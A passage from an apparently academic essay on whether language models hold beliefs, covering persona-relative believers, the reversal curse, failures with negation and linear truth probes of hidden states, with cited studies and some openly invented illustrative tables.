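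Posttraining reduces this problem by training a model to answer mostly as one helpful assistant, but it leaves open which entity has the assistant's beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates in *Where is the Mind?* They report that Chalmers rejects the model itself partly because it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. He prefers the thread, a conversation together with whatever models take part in it. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance, one model as it runs in one conversation, is a better candidate.

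These two views differ when a company switches models partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". A feature for the word "rabbit" was active in its hidden states before the line began, and helped steer the line towards that word. If another model took over after two words, it would receive the words but not the internal plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the two models contradicted each other about a fact, one believer would have changed its answer according to the thread view, while two believers would disagree according to the virtual instance view.

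Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views on which the believer is a persona, a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. One view limits the believer to a persona in a single conversation, while the other counts the same persona as one believer wherever the model adopts it. Both views would treat a model's usual assistant and a villain that a user got the model to play as separate believers, even within one conversation. Some evidence supports this separation, since a direction in the hidden states that marks claims as true or false can depend on the persona.

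Attributing beliefs to separate conversations or characters, rather than to the model as a whole, can explain a contradiction. If only one of two users has told the model that a shop has moved, the model should give them different directions because the two conversations contain different information. If a user asks the model to answer as a medieval physician would, the answer may conflict with the assistant's usual advice. The physician's answers to related questions should differ too, which gives us a reason to recognize a character with beliefs of its own.

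Counting each conversation as a separate quasi-agent, as Chalmers does, can also explain a contradiction away. Researchers usually test each wording in a fresh conversation, so on his view no such test could show a quasi-agent contradicting itself. But the conversations share the same weights and differ only in the wording of the question. Different training could explain why two bank clerks give callers different answers about a fee. But if the clerks had exactly the same training and one caller said "charge" where the other said "fee", the fact that there were two clerks doesn't explain why the word mattered.

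We should therefore count two believers only if something besides the conflicting answers separates them, such as different information, a different instruction, or a set of related answers that change together. Norby similarly demands that fragments explain something beyond the behaviour that led people to propose them.

### Separating the causes

Asking both wordings in one conversation would guarantee that both answers come from the same thread, but the model could copy its first answer. A better experiment would use fresh conversations and control for each cause in turn. Researchers could write several hundred yes-or-no questions in ten wordings each, have people confirm that the wordings mean the same thing, and collect 30 answers to each wording at temperature 1. They would then repeat the test with an instruction that fixes the persona. The table gives invented results.

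| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Two wordings, scored by matching strings | 40% |
| Two wordings, scored by meaning | 30% |
| The same wording twice, scored by meaning | 18% |
| Two wordings with the persona fixed, scored by meaning | 27% |
| The same wording twice with the persona fixed, scored by meaning | 18% |

Here rigid scoring accounts for 10 points of disagreement and chance for another 18, so the remaining 12 depend on the wording. Fixing the persona lowers those 12 points to 9, so changes of persona probably account for the other 3. To test whether rewording affects answers more than other changes to the prompt do, the researchers could also add irrelevant sentences to the original questions, as Wu and colleagues did. If that alone produced 9 points of disagreement beyond chance, the model would be sensitive to any change in the prompt.

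They would still need to look at individual questions, because an average of 9 points can arise in different ways. Nine questions in every hundred might switch from a certain yes to a certain no when the wording changes. Or every question might shift by 30 percentage points, say from 95% yes to 65% yes, since 0.3² is also 0.09. In that case the model would still usually say yes to both wordings, and only its confidence would have changed.

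## Whether a fact that can be recalled in only one direction is known

Reversing a question swaps the name it mentions with the answer it asks for, whereas rewording it normally changes neither. For example, the reverse of "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Models' failures on reversed questions are more systematic than their failures on reworded ones, and researchers have a clearer idea of the cause.

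### The original experiments

OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training text secret, so Berglund and colleagues couldn't check whether it contained the fact about Tom Cruise in both orders. So they also trained models on facts they had made up, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. They gave GPT-3 further training, called fine-tuning, on thirty paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always had the name first, and others always had the description first.

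They then asked questions with wording that had not appeared in the training text. When a question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time (descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly). When a question reversed the order, the model was almost never right.

A model that gives a wrong answer might still assign the right one a slightly raised probability, in which case asking many times would eventually produce it. To check this, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training text. They found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, and in eleven of them the right name was on average slightly less probable. Training the model on other facts in both orders, so that it could learn that such facts are reversible, didn't help.

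In the celebrity test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the child only in the 1,573 cases where it had correctly named the parent, so its 33% success rate is for facts it had already recalled in the other direction. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of its failures. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

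### Why learning one direction doesn't teach the other

In an invented example, the training text contains "Orla's husband is Quill" but never mentions Quill before Orla. Each name is a single token.

1. The model reads "Orla's husband is" and gives "Quill" a probability of, say, 1%.
2. Training compares this prediction with the real next token and adjusts the weights to make "Quill" more probable. This changes how the model processes "Orla", so that its hidden state after "Orla's husband is" favours "Quill".
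3. After many repetitions, the probability of "Quill" reaches 95%.
4. Someone then enters "Quill's wife is". To answer correctly, the model needs a hidden state that favours "Orla" after it reads "Quill". Training has never rewarded that, because it only ever required the model to predict "Quill" from "Orla".

Berglund and colleagues call this kind of training myopic because each adjustment improves the current prediction without regard to questions the model might be asked later.

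Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a simplified model with one layer. Let W(Quill → Orla) be the support that reading "Quill" gives to the answer "Orla", and let Bea be another wife in the training text. After training in the forward direction only, the difference between the two women's scores for the prompt "Quill's wife is" comes to

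W(Quill → Orla) − W(Quill → Bea) = 0

so the right name has no advantage over the wrong one. This matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3, although the proof doesn't cover a model of that size. For larger models, they cite a study by Roger Grosse and others, which estimated how much individual training examples had influenced a model's output. Examples with the two items in the right order had far more influence than examples with them reversed.

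### Newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. If an article says that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reverse question asks which band first played there. The study counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could complete it when given the preceding text of the article, and compared the two directions on these facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when asked directly and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, both figures rose and the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. Rewording the questions had no significant effect on the scores in any of 104 comparisons, though individual answers may still have changed.

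The gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but the two tests aren't comparable. The web probably states many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so GPT-5 may have learned each direction separately. Invented facts avoid this problem. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) used Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities to test models trained to reason before they answer, and concluded that strict reversal remains a challenge. A model can avoid reversal by proposing a name and checking it against the forward fact, but models don't check reliably.

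Related facts may explain why reasoning helps so much with Oasis and so little with Daphne Barrington. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when models reason about simple factual questions, they rarely derive the answer in steps. They often mention related facts instead, and these make the right answer easier to recall. A model asked about the Boardwalk club could write about Manchester bands until it came to Oasis. It has no related facts to mention for Daphne Barrington, because the researchers made her up and connected her to nothing else.

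When Calderon and colleagues gave models a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. That doesn't follow, because the options include "Oasis", so a model can start from the band and recall the club, which is the direction it learned. But a model that does this is still using the forward fact to answer a question it didn't learn to answer, which we would expect of a belief.

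### What the model is missing

A typical reversed question changes both the relation, such as from "husband" to "wife", and the order of the names. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families and left out one direction of some of the facts. For example, a model might read that A is the father of B, but never that B is the son of A. Asking who the son of A was then required the model to connect "son" with "father", but kept the names in their original order. Under suitable training conditions, accuracy on such questions exceeded 95%, but it dropped substantially when the names also changed places. Diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, didn't show this drop.

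This weakens the suggestion that GPT-4 could believe one sentence about the Cruise family and not the other because "mother" and "son" are different concepts. Zhu and colleagues' models could get from "father" to "son" as long as the names were in the right order. If GPT-4 is similar, the difference between the concepts doesn't explain why it fails to recall the other sentence.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest why order matters. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on facts in which a single symbol stood for each person, and these models learned to reverse facts well. Transformers that have to read and write ordinary names do not, and Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. First, a model represents Quill one way in its early layers, when it reads his name, and another way in its late layers, when it is about to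 output it. It may fail to connect the two representations as belonging to one person, which they call a failure of binding. Second, what the model learns about people with similar names interferes during training. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts representations of people instead of their names, and it could reverse facts. It did worse as more people shared a first or last name, which fits the second explanation.

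If binding is the problem, it should help to teach a model that "Orla's husband" and "Quill" are the same man. Ma and colleagues did something close to this, although they weren't testing Wang and Sun's idea. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 couples, using sentences of three kinds:

- "The name of Orla's husband is Quill."
- "The wife of Orla's husband is Orla."
- "The name of Quill is Quill."

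Only the first states who is married to whom, yet accuracy on questions like "The wife of Quill is?" rose from near zero to about 50%. Roughly, the model learned that "Orla's husband" has the name Quill and the wife Orla. Because "Quill" has the same name, the model associated him with the same wife. In the same way, a model might learn that someone who lives in Japan speaks Japanese, and extend this to another person who lives there.

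The remedy is fragile. It failed when the second sentence was simply "The name of Orla is Orla." Accuracy fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. The models were also prone to a shortcut, answering that Quill's wife is Quill. Still, the experiment shows that a left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts it has never seen reversed. Overall, the evidence suggests that models understand inverse relations well enough but don't reliably connect a person they read about with the same person when that person is the answer.

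### One stored fact or two

Another remedy is to hide words at random during training and have the model fill them in from the words on both sides. Hiding "Orla" in "Orla's husband is Quill" trains the model to predict Orla from Quill. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used this method on the fictional celebrities. BERT-large then answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, and Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, answered 45%. When the researchers never hid the name that came first, both scores fell to 0%. The models therefore needed practice in predicting the first name and had not inferred the reverse from the forward fact.

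Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared a model's hidden states when it recalls a fact forwards and backwards, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the model probably stores two separate entries, though they acknowledge that the probe would miss a more complicated connection. However, they took the hidden states just before the model gave its answer. Since the two answers are different names, we would expect the states to differ somewhat even if both drew on one stored fact.

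Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, seem to disagree, because they argue that the forward and reverse directions share stored evidence. They study diffusion models that learn by filling in hidden words. In their one-layer version, the support that "Quill" gives to "Orla" is

attention × W(Quill → Orla)

where the attention depends on where the words stand in the sentence but W does not. What the model learns by completing "___ is married to Quill" therefore also helps it to complete "Quill is married to ___". That explains why practice with one word order carries over to the other. But recalling Quill from Orla still uses a different number, W(Orla → Quill). On this point, the theory agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues that each direction of recall has its own entry.

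Two entries could still amount to one belief if they always changed together. Suppose Orla divorces Quill and marries Tom, and the model learns this only from the sentence "Orla's husband is now Tom." Someone with a single belief about the marriage would stop saying that Quill's wife is Orla. A model with two independent entries might update one and keep the other, and there is some evidence that models do this. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Kevin Meng and others, who edited facts in a model's weights and found that the edits didn't carry over to the reverse direction.

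### When the reversed question isn't equivalent

Researchers often write that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", but the second doesn't always follow from the first. If Quill is a dentist, "Which dentist is there?" still has many right answers besides him. Jeon and colleagues explain that they use the two formulas as shorthand for a fact and a reversed question whose answer follows from it. Wang and Sun used only relations that pair each person with exactly one other.

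Even a valid reversal can change what counts as a good answer. More than one woman may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so someone asked about her son could reasonably say they don't know which woman is meant. A parent may also have several children, which is why Berglund and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer at least once in ten tries. These ambiguities don't explain the results for invented facts, where each description was meant to fit only one person and the models still gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

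### Believing one sentence and not the other

If the two sentences about the Cruise family do express one proposition, GPT-4 can't simply believe what one expresses and not what the other expresses.

One could avoid this conclusion by dividing propositions more finely. Wang and Sun's idea suggests a better way to divide them than the difference between "mother" and "son". A woman might know a Mrs Pfeiffer who lives upstairs, and read in a magazine that an actor's mother has that name, without realizing that they are the same person. She believes something about the actor's mother that she doesn't believe about her neighbour. A model that has separate representations of Pfeiffer as an answer and as a topic might be in a similar position. But the woman has a reason to keep the two apart, since for all she knows they are different people. The model would have to be in her position with almost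 everyone it had read about in only one order.

The sceptical view that GPT-4 has no belief, only an association that leads from one name to the other, explains why Berglund and colleagues found no trace of the right name in the reverse direction. It is less convincing about the forward direction, where GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time on questions it had never seen. An association that works for any way of asking about Orla's husband already does much of what a belief would do. Being one-way doesn't make it a *mere* association either, since an ordinary phone book also works only from name to number.

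A defender can say that GPT-4 has the belief but can reach it only through Cruise's name. In Elga and Rayo's access table, the information would appear in a row for prompts that mention him. Calderon and colleagues' image of lost keys fits many Wikipedia facts, because models that can reason first recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they don't otherwise know. The image fits invented facts less well, because it implies that the model once had access, and training never gave the model a way to get from *A Journey Through Time* to Daphne Barrington. It would be more accurate to say that the model stored the information under only one of the two names.

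On Schwitzgebel's view, GPT-4 has the dispositions that start from Cruise and lacks those that start from his mother. How much this matters depends on the fact. A model that can name the antidote to a poison, but not the poison that a given antidote treats, has the half that a doctor needs in an emergency. But if the police have a suspect's alias, a model that can only get from real names to aliases won't help them.

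Whether a model knows a one-way fact depends partly on how knowledge is defined. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it usually answers correctly in both directions and in both of the wordings they tried, which excludes one-way facts. But if knowledge requires only a safe true belief, a missing answer in one direction counts little against it. A model with a stable forward belief could then know who Cruise's mother is and still be unable to say who her son is.

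### What success within the prompt adds

GPT-4 can infer the reverse of a statement given in its prompt, so the reversal curse is not a general inability to draw inferences.

A model's success at reversing a fact stated in its prompt tells us less about what it believed beforehand. If a man reads "Orla's husband is Quill" on a card and then says who Quill's wife is, we can't infer that he believed they were married yesterday. In Chalmers's terms, success within the prompt shows a current judgment but not a standing belief. The task is also easier, because the prompt contains the answer. If the prompt mentions only two people, the model can succeed by naming whichever one the question leaves out, so a prompt that described ten couples would be a better test.

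A sceptic can also argue from the contrast between prompt and weights. A believer can use what she believes as a premise, but the model seems to have both the premise and the rule and still doesn't draw the conclusion. A defender can answer that the model fails to recall the premise. Once it has written "Orla's husband is Quill" in its own reasoning, the fact is in the prompt and the model can reverse it. But to write that sentence it first has to produce Orla's name, and Quill's name doesn't lead it to hers. People also fail to draw conclusions from premises that don't occur to them. The sceptic's argument would be stronger if the model could recall the forward fact and still not use it.

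### Using the fact in new inferences

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) looked for failures of that kind. It fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked questions that combined two of them. Suppose Orla's husband is Quill, and Quill was born in Tarn. To say where Orla's husband was born, a model has to use both facts, but it doesn't have to reverse either. The models recalled each fact perfectly and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

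That result favours the sceptic, but the training method may explain it. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning stores "Quill" as something to say, while the second step needs him as someone to ask about. Wang and Sun suspect a similar mismatch in reversal. When the researchers stored facts in the form the model reads them in, it combined them more often than it combined facts it already had. So a failure with facts added by ordinary fine-tuning may be weak evidence about what the model learned in pretraining.

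A better test would teach a model one invented fact in one direction, then check whether the model uses it in ways the training didn't cover. Researchers can implant facts quite easily. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model absorbed claims from documents even though it rated many of those documents as artificial. The table shows what we should expect after a model learns that Orla's husband is Quill.

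| Test | If it has only a verbal association | If it has a belief filed under Orla |
|---|---|---|
| Advise Orla on whom to name as her spouse on a form | Often fails | Names Quill |
| Choose Quill's wife from four women | Guesses | Chooses Orla |
| Name Quill's wife without a list | Fails | Fails |
| Learn that Orla has married Tom, then advise her on the form again | Often fails | Names Tom |

Both hypotheses predict the same result only on the simple reversed question, so that question is the least useful for deciding between them. If the model passed only some of the other tests, that would support the view that it has part of the belief, and the results would show which part. The researchers should run each test with and without written reasoning. A model that passed only when it could first write down "Orla's husband is Quill" would be able to recall the fact, but it would not be using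 it silently, the way people use most of what they believe.

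## Whether failures with negation show that a model does not grasp what it affirms

Unlike rewording a question, adding "not" to it should usually change the answer. Someone who believes the last bus leaves at ten will reject the statement that it doesn't. If she agreed with both statements, we would doubt that she had any view about when the bus leaves. Believing something seems to involve ruling something out, and a system that affirms a statement and its denial equally readily doesn't rule out either one.

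Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time both to "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" and to "Is it false that Madrid is the capital of Spain?" Its answers to the first question suggest a credence of 0.9 that Madrid is the capital, and its answers to the second suggest 0.1. Averaging the two to cancel out a general preference for "yes" gives 0.5, as we would expect from a model with no information about Spain.

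This argument is about rejecting the denial of what one affirms, but most experiments test the word "not", and it is possible to do the first without understanding the second. A dog that expects food in its bowl is surprised to find the bowl empty, although it can't understand the sentence "There is no food in the bowl." Similarly, a language model might treat only Madrid as the capital of Spain and still mishandle sentences that contain "not".

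### From BERT to instruction training

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) asked BERT and similar models to fill in blanks. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group of facts they tested, BERT-large gave the same first choice with and without "not" 45% of the time, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time. Allyson Ettinger also found clear failures with negation in *What BERT is not* (2019), although her test sets were small.

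Kassner and Schütze then trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in blanks in an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It learned about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly, even though they followed the same patterns. The model learned to handle "not" only with a little further training to classify sentences as true or false, after which it classified every new sentence correctly.

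Larger models did no better at first. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, gave models prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured how heavily their predictions favoured wrong words, such as "painkiller". The score, where higher is worse, was 0.08 for a model with six billion parameters and 0.17 for GPT-3, which is far larger. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse, at 0.20. But the same training raised accuracy from 27% to 64% on one set of inference problems that required reasoning with negation.

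InstructGPT still had trouble with problems such as whether a man who does not own a dog must also not own a mammal. That doesn't follow, since he may own a cat. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that owning a dog means owning an animal, and wrongly applied the pattern to the negated sentence. They also found in a small test that ChatGPT did well on some of their hardest examples, and warned that their results might not hold for newer models.

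### The same answer to the opposite question

Newer models still have trouble with at least one kind of negated question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" They built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks cover real facts, two cover invented people and places described in the prompt, and two cover pictures. The negated questions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

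Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on about half of the pairs. For ordinary questions that a model had answered correctly, they measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. Averaged across the benchmarks, the rate ranged from 37.4% for Gemma 3-27B to 71.1% for Llama 3.1-8B. It was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When models changed their answers, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

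Yoon and colleagues found that the six open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, as measured by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, though the strength of the effect varied. We might expect the opposite if repetition showed that a model had no view, because the model would then repeat itself mostly where it was unsure. But the result doesn't refute the sceptic, because if a model merely associates "Spain" and "capital" with "Madrid", the strongest associations should also be the hardest for an added "not" to overcome.

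### What "not" does inside a model

Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B, to see how they arrive at a different answer. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons, which can make particular outputs more likely. When Gemma handles "What is not the capital of Spain?" correctly, roughly the following happens:

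1. Information about "not" passes to the words that specify the kind of answer wanted, "the capital of", and from there to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.
2. At the end of the prompt, this information shifts the hidden state in much the same direction whatever the question is about.
3. Heads that would normally retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain".
4. Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
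5. Certain neurons promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

The researchers tested this account by reversing some of the steps. Subtracting the shared direction from Gemma's hidden state restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, but the effect was much smaller in the Llama and Qwen models.

The same changes were weaker when Gemma repeated its answer. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in 256 neurons made Gemma abandon the repeated answer in about 41% of failures. The favoured alternative could also cause failures, because if the model usually answers "Paris" to negated questions about capitals, it will tend to do so even when the question is about France.

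Gemma reduces its retrieval of "Madrid" instead of retrieving it and then ruling it out. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with human negation, in which the original answer helps a person decide what to exclude. Gemma's process resembles trying not to think of a word, which can fail when the word comes to mind too easily. However, Yoon and colleagues found no evidence that the attention heads they studied supported the original answer more strongly when the model failed than when it succeeded, so the link between confidence and repeating the original answer remains partly unexplained.

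Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, offer a different explanation. They compared the scores that six open models gave to a right and a wrong answer for prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The right answer scored higher for only 45–58% of negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of ordinary ones. Yet adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction 95–98% of the time. In the two models they studied most closely, the middle layers often built a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promoted "solid". Attention heads in later layers then counteracted this by promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy to 64–69%.

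On this account a competing process overrides the correction, whereas Yoon and colleagues think the correction is too weak. The two groups used different prompts, so both could be right. In either case the models respond to "not", which gives a defender of model beliefs some independent evidence that a repeated answer is a failure of expression. This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction, however small, and because a model can respond to "not" without believing anything about Madrid.

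Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. After training, it changed its answer to 96.6% of negated trivia questions, up from 58.1%, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed almost the same. On the five benchmarks they hadn't used in training, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85%. This suggests that the model already had the facts and only had to handle "not" better. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because a breakdown in the same paper gives rates of only 67.1% and 40.2% for two groups of questions.

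Changing the answer isn't always a sign of understanding either. When the researchers simply trained Gemma to produce alternative answers, it changed its answer about as often, but mostly by repeating a few stock replies. When the stock reply was the same as the original answer, Gemma changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, less often than before training.

### Odd questions

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question because nearly every city in the world is a correct answer, and people would seem to have little reason to ask it. A reader might assume that "not" was a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, so we don't know how often a person would do this.

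GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed all the negated questions and rejected about 17% of them, and three of the researchers reviewed a sample of 240. But the instructions were to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", so a strange question could pass if it was grammatical. However, some questions use "by no means", which is hard to mistake for a typing error. If models repeated their answers just as often on those questions, misplaced helpfulness would be a less likely explanation.

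Models also repeated their answers when asked the negated question with the relevant fact in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 65% of its correct answers about one set of invented worlds. It did better with pictures, but still repeated about 26% of its answers on one benchmark, which includes questions like "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" The negated wording is a more plausible cause of these failures than the lack of a view, because the shirt is in the picture and the model names its colour correctly when the question leaves out "not".

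### Judging, answering and inferring

A model could fail with negation in at least three ways, because the following abilities are different:

- **Judging a negated statement:** calling "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" false.
- **Answering a negated question:** naming another city when asked what is not the capital of Spain.
- **Drawing an inference from a negation:** concluding that a meeting won't be in Madrid after learning that it won't be in Spain's capital.

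Asking a model to judge a denial is the most direct test of whether it rejects that denial. To answer a negated question, the model must also take an odd request literally and find an alternative. To draw the inference, it must combine the negation with what it knows about Spain. InstructGPT's training improved most of its inferences but not its completions, which suggests that these abilities can develop separately.

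In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about what follows from words such as "probably" and "must". For example, a prompt might say that Savir must be at the party and ask, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The negated version asks, "Is it false that…?" The prompt contains all the information needed, so a wrong answer can't be a failure to recall a fact. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better with it on.

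Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid conclusions when the question was affirmative, but answered correctly only 63.6% of the time when the question was negated. It could therefore draw an inference and still give the wrong answer about the conclusion's negation.

But some of these wrong answers may not be mistakes. When the question asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", Sonnet was right 78.5% of the time. When it asked whether the conclusion was "not correct" or "not valid", Sonnet was right only 17.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so on the "not" questions both models were systematically choosing the answer the researchers marked wrong.

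Hasan and colleagues note that these questions are ambiguous. "Is it not correct that Savir will come?" often invites agreement, and "yes" then means that he will come. Scored on that reading, Sonnet's accuracy is 82.5% and Opus's is 79.2%, slightly better than with "incorrect" and "invalid", so the models may have understood the questions in the ordinary way. But models also have difficulty with negative questions that are worded more clearly. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71% for "Is it true that…?" and 58.4% for "Is it false that…?"

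Some models seem to affirm almost everything. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, accepted 99.7% of valid conclusions, but also about 97% of invalid ones when the question contained no negation. Its "yes" is therefore almost no evidence of whether it thinks a conclusion follows. Hasan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on questions whose right answer was yes with its accuracy on those whose right answer was no. Only nine models scored above 50% on both. Leaving out the negated questions raised the number only to ten, so the main problem was often a preference for one answer, which negation only made easier to see.

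### Testing the belief without the word "not"

A believer must reject the denial of what it believes, but we can test this without using "not". For example, "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" contains no negative word but is incompatible with Madrid being the capital. GPT-4 passed a test of this kind when it contradicted Schwitzgebel's suggestion that the capital of France was Nice. The table shows what to expect from a model that repeats "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

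| Test | Believes it, but takes "not" for a slip | Believes it, but handles "not" badly | Only associates "Madrid" with "capital of Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Barcelona the capital of Spain?" | No | No | Unreliable |
| "These papers must go to Spain's capital. Should I send them to Barcelona?" | No | No | Unreliable |
| "What is not the capital of Spain?" with a note that "not" is deliberate | Another city | Often Madrid | Often Madrid |

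Researchers would need to ask about many countries and include questions whose right answer is yes, because a model that always said no would pass the first two tests. They should also include tempting wrong answers, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. A model that relied on the close association between the two might accept Sydney, while one that believed the capital was Canberra should reject it.

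If a model accepted Sydney as Australia's capital as readily as Canberra, that would be strong evidence that it didn't believe Canberra was the capital. If it rejected Sydney, gave advice consistent with Canberra being the capital, and failed only when "not" appeared, the natural conclusion would be that it believed the fact but had a poor command of "not". To test this, researchers could ask it similar negated questions about the colour of a box described in the prompt. If it made the same mistakes there, the problem would not be specific to what it had learned about Australia.

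A poor command of negation could still limit what a model believes. If it is given the sentence "No buses run on Sundays" and then advises someone to take the Sunday bus, it has failed to form the belief the sentence expresses and may even have formed the opposite one.

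## Whether internal states or outputs reveal what a model believes

A model's hidden states may indicate the right answer even when its output is wrong. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but a probe of its hidden states classifies "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true. Whether this shows that the model believes the capital is Canberra, despite its answer, depends on what the probe detected and what the model does with it.

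### How a truth probe works

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe how researchers train a truth probe:

1. They collect several thousand statements, about half of them true, and label each one as true or false.
2. They give the model one statement at a time and record its hidden state at the last word, since the hidden states at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
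3. They adjust the probe until it gives numbers near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
4. They test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. If the hidden state were 2, −1 and 0.5 and the weights were 1, 0.5 and −1, the total would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The usual formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), converts this into a 73% probability that the statement is true. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

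The first results were encouraging. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched without labels for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation are classified oppositely. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on a model's activations for labelled statements about five subjects, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy averaged 83% at the best layer of Llama 2-7B. In the same year, Liu, Casper and colleagues borrowed the term "cognitive dissonance" for disagreement between a model's outputs and its internal representations of truth.

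Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't rely on her bones to say how old she is.

### Probes that failed on "not"

A probe may also detect something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and the probes classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When they trained probes only on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to only 53–60% when they added the affirmative versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple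 affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found evidence that this failure comes mostly from the probe rather than from the models' own trouble with "not". They identified two directions in the hidden states of several models. True statements lie on the positive side of the first direction, whether or not they contain "not". True and false statements swap sides along the second direction when they are negated, so a statement's position there depends on whether it would be true without its "not". The table illustrates this with invented scores.

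| Statement | General direction | Other direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain (true) | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Barcelona is the capital of Spain (false) | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain (false) | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Barcelona is not the capital of Spain (true) | +2 | −3 | −1 |

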